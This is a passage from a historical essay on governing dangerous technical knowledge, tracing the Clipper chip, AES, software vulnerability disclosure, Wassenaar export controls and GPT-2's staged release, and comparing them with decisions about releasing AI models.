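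That spring, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow mechanism around Skipjack. Outside experts invited by NIST had examined Skipjack itself and judged it strong. The NSA had given Blaze a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. A receiving chip could not confirm the serial number or the encrypted session key in the package. It depended on the checksum, whose 16 bits allowed only 65,536 values. A user could try random packages on a chip until one passed, which would take about that many attempts. The other party could then decrypt the message as usual, but the FBI would find nothing useful in the package. ACM's panel thought the trick would work for email but probably not for the secure telephones of the time.

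The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page. Blaze believes Clipper would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies, and software could increasingly do the same work at almost no extra cost. Industry experts expected the chip to add about $60 to the price of a product. Only AT&T ever made a full product with it. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) remained in effect until October 2015, when the agency withdrew it as obsolete.

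Police's worst fears did not come true in the following years. Blaze reports that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence, because they could usually get the messages or keys from someone's computer. These figures may understate how much evidence police lost, since they leave out any wiretaps police did not request because they expected encryption to defeat them.

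### The 1996 study and the end of strict export controls

Congress had meanwhile asked for an outside study of cryptography policy as a whole, which the National Research Council published as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The sixteen-member committee included a former attorney general, a former deputy director of the NSA and people from the computer industry. Its chair, Dam, told legislators that the conclusions were unanimous. Thirteen members held security clearances and could see classified evidence.

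The cleared members of the 1996 committee concluded that people could debate the broad outlines of cryptography policy without the classified evidence. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* quotes their view that public consensus and government secrecy about private-sector security were "largely incompatible". Their finding was hard to dismiss because most of the committee could look at the secrets, whereas the study group of 1980 had been unable to test the NSA's claims. But the finding covers general policy, so it helps less with a case like the classified AI threshold of 2026, which officials apply to one model at a time.

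The committee wanted the government to encourage wide use of encryption. It accepted that police and intelligence agencies had legitimate needs and proposed loosening export controls without abolishing them.

By then the controls were costing American companies business. An industry association had, by March 1994, found 152 foreign products that used DES. One small firm, Semaphore, could not compete for seven contracts worth a million dollars because it could not export its equipment. Intelligence officials countered that a foreign organisation worried about eavesdropping would not trust a program from the internet, and would want a well-made product from a known company, which usually meant an American one. They knew strong encryption would spread eventually, but they valued every year of delay, since it is easier to keep up with a communication system already broken than to break into a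 new one. The controls may well have delayed that spread for a time.

The controls also covered source code, the text of a program as its author writes it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over the rule that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. He won in the district court in 1996 and 1997. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals ruled two to one that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression protected by the First Amendment. The majority held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. At the government's request, the court ordered a rehearing by a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion (Wikiwand, *Bernstein v. United States*), so the appeal left no binding precedent.

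In January 2000 the government began letting companies export mass-market products with strong encryption without a special licence. Bernstein's lawsuit, lost sales and foreign competition all contributed to the change, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

Inman and Hellman, early opponents, both later had second thoughts. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' secrets. Hellman still thinks he was right about the need for encryption, but he regrets listening to his ego instead of trying to understand both sides.

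### The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST chose the replacement for DES by open competition. In September 1997 it invited anyone to submit a cipher for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Fifteen candidates from twelve countries entered the first round, according to Nextgov's *NIST names finalists in AES development* (1999).

Cryptographers around the world then tried to break the candidate ciphers. Entrants had a strong incentive to take part, because breaking another cipher could remove a competitor. Vincent Rijmen, who had co-designed the Belgian entry Rijndael, and Lars Knudsen, who had worked on two other candidates, published weaknesses in the Australian entry LOKI97. At the first conference, in August 1998, cryptographers in the audience found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry. These discoveries did no harm because nobody relied on the ciphers yet.

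In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. NIST said it had considered papers, conference remarks and its own tests. People had run the ciphers on machines ranging from large computers to smart cards. The second round included another conference, and comments closed in May 2000. This time the NSA took part openly. It tested how the finalists would perform in hardware, and NIST published the NSA's report.

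On 2 October 2000 NIST picked Rijndael, designed by Rijmen and Joan Daemen. All five finalists appeared secure enough, so NIST chose by the combination of security, speed and flexibility. It published its reasons, took comments on a draft for 90 days and issued the standard in 2001.

The public had no vote in the contest, and NIST's staff made the final choice. Outsiders could check that choice because they had the designs, the criteria and each other's attacks. With DES, they had argued about the key length without knowing how the NSA and IBM had chosen it. Clipper's cipher was secret, and Blaze found a flaw in the system only after the government had approved the standard. The open procedure also made it easier for foreigners to trust an American standard, and it let the United States adopt a Belgian cipher for its own data.

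### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Some veterans of these disputes signed a letter in 2026 objecting to US restrictions on AI models, but the history of encryption only partly supports openness. Encryption is mainly a defence. When it spreads, police and spies lose information, and people can die as a result, but it is not a tool for breaking into systems. A model that writes working attacks can help a criminal shut down a hospital, so a mistaken decision to release one could do more direct harm.

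Open testing also suits ciphers unusually well. A good cipher stays secure as long as the key is secret, even if everyone knows how it works, so publishing the design does little to help an attacker. But publishing a model's weights for testing gives outsiders the dangerous capability. The AES contest is a better guide to testing safeguards than to releasing weights, because outsiders can attack safeguards while the developer still controls the model.

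Secrecy is more practical for AI than for cryptography, at least for a while. An encryption method fits in a short paper, and Gilmore needed only one copy of Merkle's paper to send it around the world. A frontier model usually stays on its developer's computers, so restrictions can hold until someone steals it or a competitor publishes something similar.

The voluntary review of the 1980s would also be hard to copy for AI. Wallerstein warned that cryptography was a special case even among the sciences. The field had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than a hundred papers a year, and the NSA knew the subject as well as they did. Few of the papers caused trouble. AI research is far larger, and companies know things about their own models that no agency can learn from a manuscript.

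Bernstein's case also does not settle whether a company has a right to release a model. He wanted to publish text that other cryptographers could read. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no one reads for their ideas, and selling access to a model is not much like publishing a paper.

Governments also had time to adapt to encryption. Inman found that the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared, because for years hardly anyone outside governments wanted to use encryption. By contrast, more than a billion people already use AI, and a new model can reach many of them on the day of its release.

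## Researchers, vendors and governments settle how software flaws are disclosed, 1988 to 2021

Cryptographers could attack the AES candidates in public because nobody relied on them yet, but software flaws usually turn up in products that people already use. Publishing a flaw warns those people but also helps attackers. Keeping it secret gives the vendor, the company that makes the software, time to write a patch that fixes the flaw. But secrecy also lets the vendor delay, and a criminal may find the same flaw in the meantime.

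In November 1988 a worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. The administrators fighting it had no agreed place to share what they knew. The US Defense Department soon funded one, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. People reported flaws to the center, which told the vendor privately and usually published nothing until a patch existed.

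Many researchers lost patience with this arrangement, because vendors that faced no publicity had little reason to fix flaws quickly. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an email list where people published the full details of flaws, a practice called full disclosure. They often included an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. On Bugtraq, the person who found a flaw decided when to disclose it, a decision CERT had mostly left to vendors.

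### Microsoft's attack on full disclosure

In 2001 worms such as Code Red and Nimda caused billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, thought security researchers had helped the people who wrote them. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), he pointed out that researchers had published step-by-step instructions for attacking every flaw the worms used. In some cases the worms contained the published exploit code, down to the file names.

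Culp wanted anyone who found a flaw to tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish what the flaw could do and how to guard against it, but not how to exploit it. He argued that administrators did not need attack instructions because they could install a patch without knowing how the flaw worked.

The copied code is good evidence that publication made the worm writers' job easier. But Culp also reported that vendors had issued patches up to a year before the worms appeared, and that few users had installed them. That so few did weakens the claim that full disclosure frightens users into protecting themselves. It also weakens the case for Culp's remedy, since waiting for a patch does little for people who never install it.

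Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). Culp announced a coalition of companies to put the essay's ideas into practice. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who covered the dispute in his newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001), thought Microsoft was leading a campaign to restrict information about flaws. Other critics said that attackers could work out the details themselves, and that defenders often needed those details. *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*, a hostile reply to Culp, complained that people had been having the same argument for almost a decade.

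By then some of them had written rules for disclosure. In 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a report. In October of that year CERT announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed. In 2003 the coalition that grew out of Culp's announcement suggested that vendors get about 30 days to produce a patch and that finders then wait another 30 days before releasing details useful to an attacker.

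These policies allowed vendors different amounts of time, but under all of them the finder was supposed to go to the vendor first. That is the core of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard published in 2014, describes how vendors should receive reports and publish advice to users. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they handle reports internally. Both are voluntary and set no fixed deadline for repairs, so finders and vendors kept arguing about how much time to allow.

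### Ninety days for a flaw in Windows

In July 2014 Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Each of its reports carried an automatic deadline. If 90 days passed without a "broadly available patch", the report would become public, as The Register (2015) recounts in its story on a Windows flaw that Google published at the end of December 2014. Google released a working exploit with that report. The deadline on another Windows flaw, Project Zero's issue 123, ran out less than two weeks later. The exchange went as follows:

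- **13 October 2014, day 0.** James Forshaw of Project Zero reports the flaw to Microsoft and grades it medium in severity, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft condemns Google for revealing another Windows 8.1 security bug*.
- **November.** Microsoft tells Google that it plans a fix for February and asks for more time. Google refuses. Its deadline is "fixed for all vendors and bug classes", in words that SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses New Unpatched Windows 8.1 Privilege Escalation Flaw* quotes.
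- **December.** Microsoft moves the fix forward to January and asks whether that will do. Naked Security's *Microsoft swings punch at Google* (2015) found no answer from Google in the public record of the case until the deadline.
- **11 January 2015, day 90.** Google's system opens the report to everyone, with sample code for an attack.
- **13 January, day 92.** Microsoft (2015) issues the patch on its regular monthly date.

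As the finder, Google set the length of the deadline, decided whether to extend it and chose to publish attack code. Microsoft decided how much effort to put into the repair and when to release it. It could ask Google to wait but could not force it to. No coordinator took part. A coordinator such as CERT can carry messages, bring in other vendors that share the faulty code and publish on its own timetable, but it cannot order a vendor to write a patch or a finder to stay silent.

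The people who ran Windows had no say, though both companies claimed to act for them. Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft, wrote in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that Google's decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", and that customers might suffer for it. Google had already defended deadlines as the best approach for users' security. Some administrators might have welcomed the two days' warning, while others would surely have preferred that Google wait, but neither company asked them. Naked Security pointed out that Microsoft itself had stopped telling the public in advance which fixes were coming only a week earlier.

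The two days probably did little damage, because an attacker needed a valid login and the ability to use it on the machine itself. Whether Google should allow exceptions to its deadline was harder to settle. A deadline without exceptions treats every vendor alike and leaves no room for lobbying. Robert Graham of Errata Security, quoted by SecurityWeek, thought Google was right to force faster repairs. He added that Microsoft had once used its dominance to control when flaws were disclosed, leaving some unrepaired for years. But Google was also setting a standard that suited it. Graham noted that Google could update its own products within a day, while Microsoft's process was slower. And Naked Security observed that patches for Google's Android system could take months or years to reach people's phones, if they arrived at all.

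Microsoft had a better argument for delay in a third case that month. According to Threatpost's *Round 2*, it postponed a patch to February after finding that the patch caused compatibility problems, and Google published the flaw on schedule. A faulty patch can break the systems it is supposed to protect, and it may lead users to put off installing the next one.

Google later softened the rule. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero discloses Edge browser bug after Microsoft didn't fix it* describes a 14-day extension for vendors close to a patch. With that extension, issue 123 would have stayed private until Microsoft fixed it.

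### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Ashish Arora and three colleagues tested the main argument for publication in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that kept their code private.

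Their result supports the view that publicity makes vendors work faster. But it measures the effect of publication itself, while a private deadline relies on the threat of publication, which may have a weaker or stronger effect. Evidence on deadlines is mostly anecdotal. According to eWEEK's *Google Disclosure of Windows 8.1 Flaw Raises Questions*, Ben Hawkes of Project Zero said that vendors had fixed most of the team's reported flaws within the 90 days. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many they would have fixed without a deadline. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them, shortened its own deadline from 180 to 120 days in March 2014. That May it published an Internet Explorer flaw that Microsoft had known about for more than 180 days, and Microsoft patched it the following month.

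In support of Microsoft's position, Betz wrote that attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported flaws before a patch came out, but exploited flaws published without a patch far more often. This is plausible, but Betz gave no figures, and the careful use of a secret flaw may never be detected and counted.

A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, since an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found in 2006 that when a vendor patched a flaw nobody had published, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. People who installed the patch late were in more danger than before its release. The worms of 2001 fit this pattern, as does the WannaCry worm, which locked up computers in British hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released the patch. A deadline can change how fast a vendor writes a patch but has much less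 effect on when hospitals install it.

### What researchers told a government survey

In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, tried to get researchers and vendors to agree on better disclosure practices. It asked for comments in March and then announced meetings open to anyone. According to *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016), by the security company Rapid7, researchers groaned because many had already sat through several such efforts. Rapid7 took part anyway. The meetings ran from September 2015 to November 2016, and the working group that studied how people disclosed and handled flaws in practice included companies, civil liberties groups, researchers and a congressional aide.

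NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports two online surveys, one of 414 security researchers in 51 countries and one of 285 software vendors and operators. Of the researchers, 92 per cent said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, 4 per cent said they typically went straight to the public, and 4 per cent said they typically told nobody.

But many who first reported a flaw to the vendor later lost patience. More than a quarter had at some point published a flaw because the vendor missed a deadline, and a further 20 per cent had considered it. Nearly all wanted some deadline, but only 18 per cent of those who expected one thought it should hold regardless of the circumstances. Most were therefore close to the position Microsoft took against Google. They mostly wanted to be kept informed, and only 15 per cent expected payment. Although 95 per cent expected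 the vendor to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, only 58 per cent had been told.

Sixty per cent of the researchers surveyed named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Reporting a flaw usually means admitting to having probed a company's product, and the company can respond by threatening to sue. The survey measured fear of lawsuits, not their number, but fear alone can stop a researcher from reporting a flaw. Freedom to set a disclosure deadline therefore depended partly on who found the flaw. Google had its own lawyers when it defied Microsoft, while half the researchers surveyed worked independently.

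The working group warned that respondents were likely to know the subject already, so the 92 per cent figure probably overstates how many finders coordinate. People also tend to describe their own conduct favourably. The result is still evidence against Culp's picture of an anarchic profession, at least by 2016.

### When the government finds the flaw

Intelligence agencies also look for software flaws, and they may want to keep them secret. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch because the vendor doesn't know about it. An agency can use one to break into the computer of a foreign spy or a terrorist, but the same flaw leaves any American who runs the program open to attack. The Obama administration set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it for use. "Equities" are the interests of different agencies.

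For years outsiders knew little about how the US government decided which software flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to leak the NSA's attack tools, and the WannaCry ransomware later used one of them. Experts demanded more openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), and in November 2017 the White House published its rules for these decisions.

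The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favors disclosing a software flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretariat and notifies the other agencies. Those with an interest in the flaw argue for disclosing it or keeping it secret. If they disagree, the question goes to a review board with ten members: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and the FBI through Justice. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

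Board members consider how many people use the product, how hard the flaw is to exploit, how likely someone else is to find it, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations and police work, and whether the agencies have another way to get the same information. They also consider the damage to relations with companies and allies if the public learned that the government had kept the flaw secret. The board can choose an option between silence and disclosure, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. It reviews the flaws it has kept secret each year.

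Agencies responsible for defence and commerce can therefore argue against the intelligence agencies. This is a real check, but it has considerable gaps. An agreement with a foreign partner or a private seller can restrict what the government may disclose, so a flaw may escape the normal process because of how an agency obtained it. Nobody from outside the government sits on the board, so a vendor cannot argue there that a patch would be easy, and a hospital cannot explain how an attack would harm it. The public gets an unclassified summary in an annual report.

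The obvious reason to keep outsiders off the board is that members discuss live operations and unpatched flaws, and a leak would give attackers a list of targets. The board therefore cannot hold open meetings, but the need for secrecy does not rule out every outsider, since most members of the 1996 cryptography committee had security clearances. Publishing the charter showed outsiders how the agencies decide but gave them no part in the decisions. The Open Technology Institute, a policy group that had campaigned to reform what it called a highly secretive process, welcomed the release in New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

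### Export controls on intrusion software

Practitioners had more success in a dispute over hacking tools. During the Arab Spring of 2011, activists discovered that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, and Privacy International and other groups pressed Britain to restrict such exports. The British and French governments took the matter to the Wassenaar Arrangement (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Its 41 member states, including the United States and Russia, agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. Members adopt changes to the lists unanimously, but the changes have no legal force until each state writes them into its own law.

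In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software", which they defined as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The control covered the technology needed to develop such software and the products that create, deliver, operate or communicate with it, such as the kits that companies sell to police forces. It did not cover the software itself.

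Few security practitioners knew about the control before it was adopted. Microsoft blamed Wassenaar's confidentiality rules, which keep most of the negotiations secret. Rights groups had pushed for the control and diplomats had drafted it, but neither had to follow it while analysing computer viruses.

On 20 May 2015 the US Commerce Department published its draft of the American rule in the Federal Register, as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The draft required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. It expressly included products for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its own network to find weak points. It also covered private research on how to exploit flaws, and made no general exception for security research. The department would presume against a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities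 or for rootkits, which hide an intruder's control of a machine.

The law did not require the department to consult anyone, because the rule concerned foreign affairs. The department still invited comments for two months, asking directly whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and received almost 300.

Google replied that it expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers in different countries discussed flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems and in person (Martin and Willis, 2015). It wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a conversation between two colleagues in California might have needed a licence.

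Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, went through the text tool by tool. Many of his graduate students were foreign, and vendors often shared technical details with his group only under confidentiality agreements, so he could not rely on the exemption for published research. The department had said that it knew of no defensive products, apart from penetration-testing tools, that the rule would catch. Bratus listed several:

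- sandboxes, sealed environments in which analysts run a captured virus and watch what it does
- deliberately weak programs that teachers use to train and test students
- a tool from Cisco that broke into a piece of ransomware to recover victims' files
- programs that write exploits automatically, to prove to a vendor that a flaw is dangerous

Officials disputed some of this. Randy Wheeler, who directed the Commerce Department's Information Technology Control Division, told reporters that the rule controlled the work of turning a flaw into an exploit, but not research into flaws (Threatpost). Privacy International also thought the alarm was overdone, and its analysis, *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), argued that the controls did not restrict researching or selling exploits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) partly blamed the American draft,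 which it said went much further than Britain's version.

Wheeler's distinction was hard to apply. Bratus explained that vendors prioritize flaws that an attacker can reliably exploit despite modern protections, and that the usual way to prove a flaw qualifies is to write the exploit. A detailed account of why an unknown flaw occurs is also most of what someone needs to attack it. Security companies had a financial incentive to exaggerate, but anyone could check Bratus's examples, which came from the wording of the rule.

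### Practitioners join the delegation

The Commerce Department withdrew its draft. At a hearing in January 2016, Garfield (2016), in *Wassenaar*, told two House subcommittees that the technology industry supported the arrangement's human rights aims but had serious concerns about the draft. In March the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would return to Wassenaar to try to remove the controls.

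From June 2016, two practitioners, Katie Moussouris and Iain Mulholland, attended Wassenaar's technical meetings with the American delegation. Moussouris ran a security company and had co-edited the ISO standards on disclosure. The two explained to officials from other countries how particular phrases would affect people defending networks. Moussouris wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill, that they represented no government department.

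The first attempt mostly failed. Every member had to agree, and the other states had less reason to hurry because, by Moussouris's account, they had already written the control into their own laws. Moussouris called the result a "bummer" (Abdollah, 2016, *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*), though the Vienna meeting did agree to aim the wording more narrowly at code that commands malicious software. Legislators from both parties urged the incoming Trump administration to keep trying.

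In December 2017 the members approved a new text. It made three main changes:

1. The control on products now applied to those designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software. The old wording had caught anything designed to communicate with it, which could include a sandbox.
2. The control on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or to cyber incident response, meaning the exchange of information needed to deal with an attack.
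3. Ordinary software updates that the owner of a system had authorised were exempt.

The White House's cybersecurity coordinator praised the result, and CyberScoop reported that researchers were broadly pleased. Hinck was more cautious, noting that the definition of intrusion software was as broad as before, so legitimate products not used for disclosure or incident response might still need a licence.

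The American rule took nearly four more years. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) adopted the 2017 text and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets exporters send these items to most countries without applying for a licence. Exporters still generally need a licence to supply the governments of certain listed countries. They also generally need one to supply private buyers in some of those countries, unless the purpose is disclosure or incident response. The exception does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. The department asked for comments again. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and the department later made it final, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*.

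The revision spared defenders a good deal of paperwork, but its effect on dissidents is less clear. European companies had kept selling surveillance tools to governments in the Middle East while the broader control was in force, as Hinck noted, so narrowing it may have removed little actual protection.

### Why the practitioners succeeded

The comments on the Clipper chip in 1993 were just as hostile, but the government changed only details. One difference was that the president had announced Clipper before anyone could comment, whereas the Commerce Department published a draft that it could withdraw without much embarrassment. Wassenaar's rules also helped, because the 2013 control had no force in the United States until the department acted, so researchers were free to work while the talks went on.

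The practitioners also knew which defensive tools the department's draft would catch, because they used those tools every day. Officials did not know this and had asked. Most of the practitioners accepted the policy's aim, so they did not have to win an argument about whether human rights mattered more than business. They objected that the draft's wording did not fit that aim, and officials could accept this without giving up the policy.

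Independent researchers also had powerful allies. Google, Microsoft and Symantec wanted much the same changes as university researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and members of Congress from both parties supported them. Independent researchers would probably have had far less success alone, since many of them feared even one vendor's lawyers. The case is therefore a poor guide to disputes in which large companies and researchers want different things.

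The 41 governments kept the decision throughout, and the practitioners never had a vote. Practitioners were uninformed in 2013, were consulted in 2015, and began advising inside the delegation in 2016. It took four years to correct the text and more than eight to get from the first control to a working American rule. Software changes slowly enough that the delay was tolerable, but a frontier model could become obsolete several times over in that period.

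### How a model differs from a flaw

Coordinated disclosure is a useful but limited pattern for releasing dangerous AI models. A developer would tell defenders first, give them a fixed time to prepare, and then open access to everyone. Developers have borrowed the practice fairly directly for reports of flaws in the models themselves, but deciding to release a model differs from disclosing a flaw in several ways.

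A software flaw affects one product or a known group of products, and somebody can repair it. Once Microsoft had patched issue 123, a user who installed the patch was protected from it. A model that finds flaws has no equivalent patch. Its developer can add safeguards, but the lasting defence is to repair the software that the model can attack, which belongs to thousands of vendors and volunteer projects. They will finish at different times, and the model may find more flaws afterwards. A 90-day deadline is therefore much less meaningful for a model than for a Windows bug, where it at least applies to a repair that one company can complete.

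Any deadline for releasing a model also looks optimistic given the evidence on patching. Code Red spread through machines whose owners could have installed a patch long before. If a developer releases a model as soon as defenders have used early access to produce patches, attackers may get it before many users have installed them.

Delaying a model also deprives the public of more than delaying an exploit does. Keeping an exploit private for three months withholds little from the public except a warning. A general-purpose model can write software, translate and teach, and a developer that withholds it because of one dangerous capability also withholds all its other uses, unless safeguards can block that capability separately. However, a developer can switch off a hosted model, while Google could not take back the attack code for issue 123.

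Software disclosure and AI release differ most in how power is divided. Disclosure works because the finder and the vendor are usually separate parties that can put pressure on each other. The vendor controls the patch, and the finder can publish the flaw if the vendor stalls. Project Zero could force Microsoft to act this way. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its own model is both finder and vendor, and it earns money from the release. An outsider who believes the developer is about to release a model too early can publish a warning, but only if the developer has given the outsider enough access to the model to know.

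## AI developers decide alone and researchers propose shared review, 2016 to 2022

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model usually has competitors, any of which may be able to build and release a similar model. Three Oxford researchers had already explained why this is a problem even when everyone involved means well.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members can each take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each member wants to act only if doing so would benefit everyone, but they estimate the action's value separately and make mistakes. A harmful action will happen if even one member mistakenly judges it beneficial. The group therefore acts too often, and the problem grows with the size of the group.

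Suppose five developers can each release a model that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 41 per cent that at least one releases the model. With twenty developers, that chance would be about 88 per cent.

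If the five instead agree to decide by majority vote, at least three must make the same mistake. There are ten possible groups of exactly three mistaken developers, five groups of four, and one group of five:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The chance of a harmful release falls to about 0.9 per cent. Giving every developer a veto would reduce it further, to one in 100,000, but would also block more beneficial models. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a beneficial model harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 per cent.

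| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a good model |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Every developer has a veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as also working in reverse when any one member can veto a decision, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Whether wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly blocking it depends on the kind of release. Nobody can recall open weights, while a developer can still publish a wrongly blocked model later, so there is a good case for requiring more than a simple majority before an open release. The case is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off.

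In the original, more general model, each member's estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, the chance that at least one of N members acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. With normally distributed errors and a harm equal to one standard deviation of the error, four members are enough to bring that chance to about 50%. Mildly harmful actions are more likely to be taken than disastrous ones, because fewer people misjudge a disaster.

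The low figure for majority voting assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but they often use the same tests and read the same research. If all five always make the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release is 10 per cent under every rule. In a more realistic case, a shared flaw misleads everyone 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise each developer errs separately about 5.3 per cent of the time. Each is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, but a majority releases the harmful model about 5 per cent of the time, six times as often as when all mistakes are independent. Extra voters are therefore most useful when they bring different evidence, which is a practical argument for including people from outside the AI companies.

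Bostrom and colleagues also noted that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among AI developers, for instance, would leave out anyone who had decided that such models were too dangerous to build. They left open whether everyone affected should vote, which is partly a question of democratic legitimacy. They also assumed that all members of the group care only about the common good, but developers earn money from releases, and a vote does not correct a bias that all the voters share.

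They suggested that members pool their evidence before deciding. If that is not possible, each member can assume they are the most optimistic of the group and discount their estimate accordingly, as a careful bidder does at an auction. Members can also defer to a rule. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the 41 per cent in the example to 10 per cent. They cited the moratorium on recombinant DNA before Asilomar as an example of a group that stopped to develop a joint procedure.

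The main objection to conformity is that it would also have stopped people who were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. The second reply is better, but it means that the result depends heavily on who gets a vote.

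### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could often continue an opening sentence with paragraphs of plausible prose. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse or to impersonate others, so it published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, training code and data.

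OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The company admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model. Some outsiders commented on drafts of the announcement, but OpenAI made the decision itself. At first it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training:

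- **February:** 124 million parameters
- **May:** 355 million, with samples of text from all four sizes so that researchers could study how to detect it
- **August:** 774 million, with a template contract for sharing models
- **November:** the full 1.5 billion, with a program for detecting its output

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. The company's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says that staff watched websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, mostly soon after the press coverage in February, but those people showed little technical skill. The staff could not see what state-backed groups were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

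OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. Under the standard contract, a partner reported on its work every four weeks and sent OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. The partner could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

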